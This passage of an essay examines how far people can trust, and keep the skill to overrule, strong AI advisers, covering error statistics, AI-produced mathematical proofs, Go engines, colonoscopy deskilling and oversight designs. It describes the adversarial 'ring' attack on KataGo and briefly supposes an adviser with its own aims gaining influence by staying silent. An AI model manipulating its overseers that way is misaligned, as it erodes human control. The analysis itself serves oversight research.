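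Later work has mostly confirmed the loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have meant that people were learning to use AI better. But the same team's larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), puts the shortfall at 0.35, based on 171 results. The earlier analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, so the problem evidently persists with newer ones. Results still vary widely across experiments, and people with an AI still do better than people alone, by 0.53. An employer or a court that must leave the decision to a person therefore has good reason to give that person an AI adviser, even if overrides lose some of its advantage.

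Despite the shortfall, even people who are less accurate than the AI can hold useful information. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points out that when researchers collect human and AI judgments independently and combine them statistically, they regularly get better results than either achieves alone. People often lose the benefit of their information when they have to decide for themselves, case by case, whether to overrule the machine.

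## Does a good record carry over to questions nobody has checked?

People deciding case by case whether to overrule an AI adviser often have little to go on except its record. Even if the adviser is honest and has no hidden aims, that record proves less than it seems to. A long run of right answers is compatible with a fairly high error rate, and many of the questions people ask never enter the record.

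### What a clean run rules out

If an adviser is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it makes no error in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large *e* could be before such a clean run would have less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − *e*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *e* gives roughly

*e* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the *rule of three*. An adviser that has won 60 disputes out of 60 may therefore still be wrong in up to 5 per cent of such disputes, at 95 per cent confidence. If its true error rate were any higher than that, fewer than one in 20 such advisers would have got through 60 disputes without a loss.

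Laplace's formula gives a much lower figure after the same 60 wins, 1 in 62, or 1.6 per cent. This is an average over all the possible error rates, while the rule of three gives a cautious upper limit, so the two don't conflict. The choice between them matters when mistakes could do serious harm. On Laplace's estimate, the botanist should override only if wrongly following the program is more than 61 times as bad as wrongly overriding it. If she plans for an error rate of 5 per cent, she should override once it is more than 19 times as bad.

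If she has 60 disputes a year with the program, it would have to be right in every one for 50 years before she could lower the limit to 1 in 1,000.

Rare disasters are the hardest to rule out. An adviser that fails badly once in 1,000 cases has a 74 per cent chance of getting through 300 cases without a bad failure (0.999 to the power of 300). If 100 hospitals each tried it on 300 patients, about 74 hospitals would see no bad failures.

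All of this assumes that the cases are independent, and errors often aren't. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts by an AI model less than a day after posting them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Right answers can be linked in the same way, so 60 wins that all rest on one correct idea are closer to one independent win than to 60.

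### Which questions enter the record

Suppose a company has followed 1,000 recommendations from an adviser and checked the outcomes of 300, of which 297 were right. The adviser's accuracy over all 1,000 could be anything from 29.7 per cent, if every unchecked recommendation was wrong, to 99.7 per cent, if every one was right. The record can't confirm that the unchecked recommendations resemble the checked ones, yet that assumption is the only reason nobody would take the lower figure seriously.

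A good record may not carry over to unchecked questions. People tend to learn the answers to short-term questions that are easy to measure. Sometimes the advice prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right, as when a judge follows an algorithm's recommendation and jails a defendant who would have come back to court. Developers also find it easiest to train a model on questions with checkable answers, because they can reward the right ones. The model will therefore probably do best on the kinds of questions that later make up its record.

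The three withdrawn manuscripts belonged to a release that shows how much selection can matter. OpenAI announced the release on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The 722 manuscripts covered 372 open problems, but the model had attempted about 4,000, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). In *Open No More* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the day as one "we will never forget". He also pointed out that the model had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given.

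A model that fails to solve a problem misleads nobody if it admits it has no proof. But a mathematician who brings the model another problem of this kind should expect about a 9 per cent chance of success, however good the published papers are. That rate also depends on who picks the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45 per cent. They also report that 42 per cent of the 372 results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Readers had to check the rest themselves. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

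### How AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The case for trusting an adviser's surprising answers is strongest in mathematics, because a proof can settle who was right. The most striking example came later the same month.

The puzzle called 3-SAT starts with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists had found ways to avoid trying every setting, but the time these methods needed still grew exponentially with the number of switches.

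In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which says that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method of solving 3-SAT with *n* switches needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. Other researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many more problems were hard. Fortnow gives examples in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). If the hypothesis were true, for instance, nobody could find *k* people who all know each other in a large network much faster than by checking every group of *k*.

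Gasarch had drafted a note two years earlier on why he believed this hypothesis and two similar ones. One reason was that many people had looked for faster methods without finding any, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. Another was "just my opinion". He published the note in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) after AI had refuted all three hypotheses.

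On 26 October, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its model had found a faster method for 3-SAT. The number of steps is still 2 to some power, but the power grows in proportion to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic released a refutation of its own soon afterwards. Its AI had also found a faster way to solve 3SUM, the problem of telling whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Gasarch had thought this needed about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, but the new method takes about *n* to the power of 1.9992.

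Nobody could have discovered that by timing programs. For a list of a million numbers, the new figure is only about 1 per cent smaller than the old one, even before counting any extra work the method involves. Without a proof, the experts would have had no reason to change their minds.

Selection also affects experts' record on hard problems, so a poor record doesn't show that their hunches are worthless. A single fast method was enough to refute the hypothesis, but proving it would also have settled P versus NP, the open question of whether every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. So for now, the experts who believed in the hypothesis could only lose the dispute or leave it unresolved. Gasarch put his own score at one out of four. The one he got right was the *unique games conjecture*, another of his favourite assumptions about hard problems, which OpenAI's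 model proved.

The refutation also created new questions that nobody has checked. Fortnow points out that a result that assumed the hypothesis may still be true. For example, finding groups of mutual acquaintances may be as hard as everyone thought, but the main argument for thinking so no longer holds.

### Accepting a proof without trusting its author

OpenAI published a Lean version of its proof along with the paper. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the model's past record doesn't affect the result. Someone who can't follow the argument can therefore rely on the check without deferring to the model.

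Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that it was "safe to assume now" that the hypothesis was "toast", though he hadn't verified the proof himself. He didn't cite the Lean check as his reason, and by then he also knew of Anthropic's paper and of simpler proofs by two other computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. He was relying on other people, and probably on the Lean check, so he didn't need to rely on the model's reputation.

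Mathematicians often rely on each other with less protection than this. Fortnow says in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he assumes a new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise. Yet he gave up on fully understanding several landmark results in his own field, and says sometimes you have to trust the authors and whoever else has read the paper.

People still have to check that the Lean statement means what they think it means, because a computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong claim. This is usually much less work than checking the proof. One of OpenAI's October papers, which is 199 pages long, proved a result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The Lean statement of the result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, which Leech and colleagues say leaves little room for rigging.

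A Lean check also doesn't explain why the result is true. Impagliazzo said the first version OpenAI sent him was completely unreadable, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and verify the proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis the proof refuted. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. They helped produce a clearer version before the release.

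About a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them. The proof's reasoning can persuade a computer scientist who reads it, as AlphaGo's jump in the fifth game persuaded the Go players.

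### Physics answers first marked wrong

Physicists have had a similar experience without Lean. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and the answers. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but an expert in a neighbouring field would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 of the 50 right.

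At first the researchers had marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. These surprising right answers are particularly convincing because each specialist had worked the problem out in advance. But the researchers looked for mistakes where Astra disagreed with the specialist, so if both had made the same mistake, the answer would still count as correct.

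Even after watching Astra outdo specialists at calculation, Chandra and colleagues don't conclude that agents are excellent physicists, and they don't trust agents to choose what to calculate. A calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something that can be calculated. In the researchers' experience, agents are bad at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding an easier one that is still interesting, and when asked to propose problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. The researchers say they can't quantify these impressions.

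### From proofs to policy

Suppose a minister asks the same kind of model whether her country should build nuclear power stations. Some people, such as the supporters of a handover whom Mills described, think the model's record on other questions should count for a lot.

A good record does carry over to some extent. People who reason well about one subject often reason well about others, and much of the work behind a policy is calculation, reading and prediction. A model that can solve research problems is probably good at all three, so the minister would be foolish to ignore its cost estimates.

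A model's proofs don't show how far its skill extends beyond mathematics. Suppose someone thinks a model this good at mathematics is equally likely to be excellent or mediocre at policy. If excellent, it gives the right advice 95 per cent of the time; if mediocre, 60 per cent. Both versions would produce the same proofs. After 372 solved problems, or 10,000, the chances are still even, and that person should expect good advice 77.5 per cent of the time. Only results in policy, or evidence about how skill in mathematics relates to skill in policy, can change that figure.

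Results in policy come slowly. If the government makes one decision of this size each year and all ten in a decade turn out well, the adviser could still be wrong up to 26 per cent of the time, again at 95 per cent confidence. (This figure comes from the exact equation, because the rule of three is too rough for so few cases.) It is also hard to tell whether a decision turned out well, since nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The doctors who tested a useless drug on imaginary patients could have left more of them untreated and compared the two groups, but the minister has only one country and can't make that comparison.

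Her decision also depends on how much cheap electricity is worth compared with an unspoiled coast. The adviser has no record on that question, just as the botanist's program had none on the value of bees.

Some of a model's advice can still be checked. If the model predicts what a power station will cost and when it will open, people can compare those predictions with the results. A model that keeps getting them right deserves more trust when it predicts the cost and opening date of the next station, but it would be a mistake to extend that trust to its advice on whether the country should build one.

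### Do people carry trust from one task to another?

The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people do carry an adviser's good record over to unchecked questions, at least between similar tasks. The researchers chose the last question by how confident the student was, so it must often have been about a different subject from the four questions that made up the adviser's record. But all the questions had two choices, and the task was still very different from asking the adviser about policy.

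The people who deferred to the robot in the drone experiment may have generalized further, trusting a machine with no record because other AI systems had succeeded, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

People don't extend their trust in AI to every task. In the experiment with paintings and sarcasm, their beliefs about what machines are good at affected how readily they used AI advice, even though the stated accuracy was the same for both tasks.

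Such ideas give people some protection against trusting a record too widely, but surprising right answers weaken that protection. After the refutations, Gasarch suggested replacing his old belief about 3SUM with a weaker one, that no method can take fewer than about *n* to the power of 1.5 steps. He joked that this would hold until AI found one that took *n* to the power of 1.499999. He no longer seems to expect his opinion to last. Someone who had seen AI overturn her beliefs about several subjects might reasonably wonder why policy should be different. The minister's calculation gives her a better answer than a feeling that machines can't do such things.

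### The ring that Go engines didn't see

An adviser can also have a serious weakness in the field where it earned its record. KataGo, the engine whose analysis supported move 37, is far stronger than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a 2022 paper, describes a way to beat it. The researchers trained a second program to find positions that KataGo handles badly. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The program learned to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then to surround and capture the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect in time.

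*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack could work even when KataGo searched for longer, taking 10 million steps for each move. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

Strong players rarely build rings like this, so KataGo could win many games without facing one. The rule of three would not have helped, because it applies only to new cases that resemble the old ones, and an attacker looks for cases that don't.

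Suppose a club player were using KataGo as her adviser in one of these games. She sees that her ring of stones is about to die, but KataGo recommends a move on the other side of the board. She should save the ring, even though her record against KataGo is hopeless and every argument for deferring to a better adviser favors its move. People can play these positions correctly without much trouble, so her objection deserves more weight here than KataGo's record suggests.

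KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. After some further training, an attacker won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo took 4,096 search steps per move. The developers then added more examples, including some from that attacker. The researchers trained a new attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo took 65,536 steps per move.

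The repairs made the attack harder, since the original attack had won more often against the unrepaired KataGo. But they hadn't removed the weakness by May 2024, even though the developers knew what the attack looked like and could produce as many examples as they wanted. An AI adviser on corporate strategy could have weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

### Right once and right every time

General-purpose models can also be unreliable on questions they seem to have mastered. In the physics test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems both with and without web access, but it didn't fail on the same four. With access, it repeatedly hit its output limit on one problem that it solved without access. On another, it made a small error only when it lacked access. A physicist who saw only the two scores might have missed these differences.

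The same score can also come from different patterns of error. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time on each try and its errors are scattered at random, it will answer the same question correctly five times in a row only about 86 per cent of the time. Another model might always fail on the same 3 per cent of questions, and it would still score 97 per cent if it had to answer each question correctly five times. People could learn which questions to doubt with the second model. The first model's errors have no pattern to learn, although asking the same question twice might expose one of them.

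If the botanist's program makes scattered errors, it could name the right disease for a leaf, and the genetic test could confirm that answer, but the program could then name the wrong disease from a second photograph of the same leaf.

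## Do people who follow a stronger machine keep the skill to object?

If the program names the wrong disease from the second photograph, only someone who can still diagnose a leaf without it will notice. After years of signing the program's reports, the botanist may have lost that skill, or she may have learned from the program and become better than ever. The best evidence on which is more likely comes from Go. Engines overtook all human players in 2016 and 2017, and professionals began training on moves they couldn't explain. Researchers have used game records to compare the professionals' play before and after.

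### Seventy years of professional moves

Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021 to measure how professional play changed after AlphaGo. For each human move, KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after both. The researchers scored the human move as 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that left the player 3 points worse off than KataGo's choice scored 97.

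The average quality of moves changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence found in no earlier game. After 2016, this move tended to come sooner. Before then, these new moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.6 points and the new ones by 1.1, which made the new moves almost as good as the others.

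Three findings suggest that the players did more than memorise the engine's moves. About 40 per cent of all human moves matched KataGo's choice, but when the researchers removed these, the rest showed a similar improvement. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, where memorised sequences are little help because about 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before by move 21. Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from the engine's preferred moves.

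So rote copying can't explain the whole improvement. Players may still have picked up general habits from the engine, such as invading corners early. A habit can work in unfamiliar positions even if the player doesn't know when it will fail.

The bigger problem for the veto is that KataGo did the scoring, so a player who came to share one of its mistakes would have scored higher for it. For example, KataGo ignored a threat to a large ring of stones, and a player who had learned to do the same would have got a perfect score for it. KataGo's judgment is so much better than a human's that moving closer to it is nearly always an improvement, but the scores don't measure whether players would notice when KataGo is wrong.

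### The first 50 moves

Some Go players doubt that humans have improved much. They say players have improved only in the first 50 or 60 moves, where they can reproduce what they have studied, and play the decisive fights later in the game no better than before. The 2023 study can't test this because it covered only the first 60 moves of each game.

The claim appears to go back to earlier work by two of the same researchers. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) used the engine Leela Zero to evaluate 1.3 million moves that 357 Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020. The average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Once players had engines of their own, this loss shrank for moves 1 to 50 but showed no visible change for moves 51 to 140, the stage that included their worst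 errors.

That fits the sceptics' view, but memorisation isn't the only possible reason. Similar openings come up often, so a player can use what she has learned about them, whereas every middle game is different. The measure may also miss a modest improvement in the middle game, though a large one would probably have shown up. A mistake lowers a player's winning chances more in an even game than in a lopsided one, so if both players now get through the opening without falling behind, the same middle-game mistakes would look worse than they used to.

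The timing of the gain is more encouraging. For 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, professionals could study its moves but couldn't test alternatives against it, and their play barely improved. It improved markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero became publicly available and players could try any alternative, see the engine's reply, and watch the estimated chance of winning change. Professionals who had no access to engines because they were doing military service didn't improve.

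Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. "Reasoning" may be too strong a word, since Leela Zero never explained why a move was good. It showed players what would happen if they chose a different move, as often as they liked, so the amount of practice may also have mattered. But the result agrees with the experiment in which chess beginners learned little from seeing only an engine's best moves. A player who can test an objection against the engine has a chance to find out what was wrong with that objection.

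*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found a similar gain in 750,990 moves from 25,033 games played between 2015 and 2019. Before the release of Leela, another public engine, in February 2017, the average professional move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's. The gap then shrank by about 30 per cent. Players made fewer errors of 10 points or more, and the worst mistake in a game shrank by 4 to 7 points. Young players improved most. But the totals work out at exactly 30 moves per game, and games in the Korean data averaged 216 moves, so this study also leaves out most of each game.

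### Two hundred patterns become twenty

Over the centuries, Go players developed standard patterns of corner play that they believed left both sides about equally well off. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked these patterns in professional games from 2003 to 2021, counting the first eight alternating moves in a corner as a pattern.

The old favourites quickly disappeared. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared before 2017, and its share then rose to 18.7 per cent. The combined share of the four most common patterns had been between 8 and 13 per cent for years, and it rose to as much as 37 per cent. The researchers also used the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the shares, which rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equally popular patterns, which fell from about 200 to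 20.

This is compatible with the finding that players now try new things sooner. That finding concerned the order of moves across the whole board, and players can combine the same few corner patterns with new moves elsewhere.

The strongest professionals converged most. In 2021, the top tenth of players used the ten most common patterns 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because better players understand more of what the engine shows them. They also found that professionals now spend less time on these patterns and more on the later part of the game, where they can't prepare with an engine. That is a sensible way to divide the work, and the new patterns are more balanced than the old ones by the engine's estimates.

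Learning from an engine makes other people's opinions less useful as a check on it. The players who doubted AlphaGo's move 37 shared a rule they had learned from people, whereas today's professionals share habits they learned from the Go engine KataGo. If one of them doubts a KataGo move and ten colleagues tell her it looks fine, they may only be repeating what they learned from the engine.

### Copying from an answer key

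Professional Go players now train by trying to reproduce an AI engine's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand them, according to a February 2026 MIT Technology Review article excerpted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, opens the engine KataGo every morning and follows the blue spot that marks its suggestion. In another passage, which towforce quotes on a chess forum in *Article* (2026), a professional named Kim says the engine seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". Lee Sedol, who has retired, told the magazine that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art.

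A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that Shin, nicknamed "Shintelligence", chose KataGo's move 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent for professionals, according to Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*. This match rate is a poor measure of deference, because any very strong player will often find the engine's move by her own calculation, even if she has never used an engine. Besides, Shin, the most engine-like player in the world, still chose a different move more than 60 per cent of the time.

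Amateurs with an engine open during a game can stop making their own decisions without realising it. Teachers at an online Go school that reopened in 2020 noticed that some students were playing better games than the teachers could. These were practice games, with no ratings or prizes at stake. One teacher later estimated that about half the students had used an engine in at least one game and that a tenth used one regularly. Some students admitted privately that they had looked up the answer when stuck on a difficult move, or that they were afraid of seeming incompetent. The teacher was shocked that they believed they were still in control and saw the engine as a tool for expressing their own ideas.

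This is one teacher's impression, and it partly depends on guesses about who was cheating. But it is believable, because an answer often looks obvious once you have seen it. A student who thinks "of course" when the blue spot appears may be unable to find the move alone, and she won't learn this from the game. The botanist could overestimate her own skill in the same way.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

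In July 2026, Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, starting each with two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Estimates of the handicap's value range from 17 to 18.5 points. He had five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns.

Shin lost the first game, in which KataGo's third move took him completely by surprise. He said afterwards that everything he had prepared was useless within two moves and that he had wanted to ask for a restart, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026).

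In the second game, Shin chose a long standard sequence that filled much of the board early and so left KataGo less room to catch up, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won by 4.5 points. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports that no professional had previously beaten KataGo in an official game. In the third game, Shin avoided fights, concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points, according to 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026).

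Shin drew a lesson from the series that bears on the human veto. He said that simply copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and "frequent, easy losses", and that building the board in his own style was far more important. KataGo's moves may well have been the best ones for KataGo, but Shin had to play the rest of the game himself. Chess grandmasters avoid some of their engines' best moves for the same reason.

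Suppose an engine recommends an attack that gives a player a 70 per cent chance of winning if she finds all of the next ten moves, and a 30 per cent chance if she misses any of them. If she has a 90 per cent chance of finding each move, she will find all ten only about 35 per cent of the time, so the attack gives her a 44 per cent chance of winning. A quiet move that wins 55 per cent of the time is better for her, although the engine would rate it 15 percentage points worse.

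A player can accept that KataGo is right about a position and still refuse its move, because she can predict what she will do next better than it can. This objection can hold however many surprising right answers KataGo has given. KataGo earned its record in games that it finished itself, so the record shows what happens when KataGo carries out its own advice. A manager can likewise reject an AI adviser's strategy because her staff couldn't execute it. But these objections require an accurate idea of one's own limits, and someone who has been copying the engine's moves without noticing is unlikely to have one.

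It is less clear whether Shin won by abandoning the engine's style. Live in the Future blames his defeat in the first game on an early counterattack, but 羊城晚报 reports that he played cautiously and avoided fighting until a small slip at move 90 forced him to attack. If so, he lost that game in much the same style that won him the third. Live in the Future also calculates from the final scores that the gap between him and KataGo fell from at least 18 points to about 7 as he became more defensive, but concedes that three games are far too few to establish this. Shin said that beating AI without a handicap is impossible at this point.

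The newspaper also noticed that KataGo's reputation affects its human opponents. When the engine starts a fight or leaves a group of its own stones undefended, they are almost certain that it has an answer ready, which influences their mood and strategy. They are usually right, but KataGo also left its rings of stones undefended when it hadn't detected the threat. An opponent who trusted its reputation could see the chance to capture a ring and decide that it must be a trap.

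### Doctors with the machine switched on

Professional Go players study with engines but decide alone in tournaments. In a 2021 paper, Choi and colleagues drew this distinction between an AI that teaches and one that assists. They noted that a calculator makes its user faster and more accurate but may weaken her arithmetic. We can therefore infer little from the gains in Go about people who see the machine's answer while they work, as many doctors do.

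The best-known evidence of lost skill in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. Some AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced an AI tool, the doctors used it for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI from before and after the doctors had become used to it.

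In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without AI. Their unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

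A fall like that would weaken their effective veto over the tool. When the tool misses an adenoma, it marks nothing, so the doctor has no advice to reject and has to spot the growth herself. If she used to notice 50 per cent of the adenomas the tool missed, and her detection rate for these also fell by a fifth, she would now notice 40 per cent.

The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning some doctors to work with AI and others to work without it, so the decline could have come from something else that changed that winter, not the tool. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have lost the habit of searching the whole screen, which they could probably recover sooner than the ability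 to recognise an adenoma. Following similar doctors at centres that never adopted the tool would help separate its effect from that of a busy winter. Retesting the Polish doctors after some months without AI would show whether their detection rate recovers.

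## Can a veto be arranged so that it survives a good record?

The Polish centres used their AI tool in only some colonoscopies. If they had used it in all of them, nobody would have learned that doctors were finding fewer adenomas on their own. An organisation could deliberately separate people's judgement from the machine's by having them answer each question before they see its answer, or without ever seeing it.

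### Two people and a machine

In the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI answer the same question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person also answers, and the majority wins. The program's record could no longer lead the botanist to drop an objection, because she wouldn't know that she was disagreeing with the program.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets. The datasets covered more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people about skin cancer, bowel lesions, fake videos, rearrests and other matters. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

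A company that adopted the tree to protect its veto would make better decisions but weaken the veto. When the AI wrongly contradicted someone who had the right answer, people who received its advice kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time, but tie-breakers supported that answer only 47 per cent of the time. On these averages, advised people stopped about 45 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, and the tree stopped about 27 per cent. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, and the tree rejected only about 8 per cent of those right answers, while advised people rejected about 18 per cent.

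The tree has less to offer when the AI is far better than the people. Its final answer differs from the AI's only when both people choose the other option. Suppose each person is right with probability *h* on two-choice questions, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all their errors are independent. The two people then stop a share *h*² of the AI's wrong answers and reject a share (1 − *h*)² of its right ones. By the earlier rule for overrides, they improve on the AI alone only if

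[*h* / (1 − *h*)]² > *a* / (1 − *a*)

Two people who are each right 80 per cent of the time can improve on an AI only if it is right less than about 94 per cent of the time. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, their veto raises accuracy to 92.8 per cent. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, they would stop about 6 of the 10 errors in every 1,000 answers but also reject about 40 right answers.

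Requiring four such people to agree on an override would help if their mistakes were independent. They would stop 4 of the 10 errors and reject fewer than 2 right answers. But people tend to find the same questions hard, which is why the tie-breakers did so badly when the AI was wrong, and why four professional Go players might all have rejected move 37.

A laboratory could instead check only the answers that both botanists contradict. In the example with the 99 per cent accurate AI, it would order a genetic test for 46 of every 1,000 leaves and find 6 of the AI's 10 errors. This still takes a lot of work, since one botanist must diagnose every leaf and a second must diagnose about a fifth of them.

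Berger and colleagues calculated their results by pairing answers that people had given in other experiments. None of these people worked under the tree, so the results can't show whether someone would keep making an effort after years of knowing that a machine and a colleague would make up for her mistakes.

### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing functions* need only one person. They interrupt someone who would otherwise accept an answer automatically. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), medicine and aviation have long used them, for instance as checklists or a rule that a doctor must consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied them as a remedy for overreliance on AI. One common version makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

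*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that forcing functions reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations of the AI's answer do. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. But forcing functions can fail too. Three versions made no difference to bias among 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and they did particularly little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The most effective versions also tend to frustrate users most, so a busy office may soon drop them.

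Requiring people to answer before seeing advice keeps them examining the question, but it does much less to stop them from dropping their objections. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues always answered first, and many still gave up correct answers they were almost sure of.

### Advisers that stay silent

A system can also be designed to give advice only when the advice is likely to help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had 1,096 people each predict how likely 50 criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. After each prediction, a program decided whether to show the person an algorithm's estimate. The program had learned from earlier predictions when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth than the person, and it showed the estimate 37 per cent of the time.

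The researchers scored each prediction as 1 minus the square of its error, so a perfect prediction scores 1. People averaged 0.719 without advice, 0.770 when they always saw the algorithm's estimate after making their own, and 0.781 when the program decided whether to show it. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. In another group, the researchers used the true outcomes to show the estimate only when the algorithm was closer, and people scored 0.825.

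People who always saw the estimate accepted it about 30 per cent of the time. The acceptance rate was 74 per cent when the program chose when to show it, and 68 per cent when the researchers showed it at random. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from seeing advice less often rather than from seeing better advice.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found something similar among people who considered themselves experts in personal finance. They accepted more advice from an AI that sometimes declined to give any, although the AI declined at random and its advice was always sound. Other participants tended to accept less. Participants never learned whether the advice was right. The self-described experts seem to have found it tiring to keep weighing the AI's opinion against their own, and when the AI advised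 on every decision, they became less willing to accept its advice as the session went on.

The selective design is useful if experts reject too much good advice, but it does not help a veto survive, and an adviser with aims of its own could gain influence by saying less. The design also changes little when the adviser is far better than the person. If the adviser is right 99 per cent of the time and the person 80 per cent, the adviser is right in 96 per cent of their disputes, so an adviser that speaks up whenever its advice would help will speak up in nearly all of them.

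### Planting errors

The botanist's laboratory can measure her effective veto because a genetic test eventually reveals every mistake. Most workplaces have no such test, but they can plant mistakes in the AI's advice and count how many their staff catch. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) calls this a *reliance drill* and compares it with the fake scam emails that companies send to their staff.

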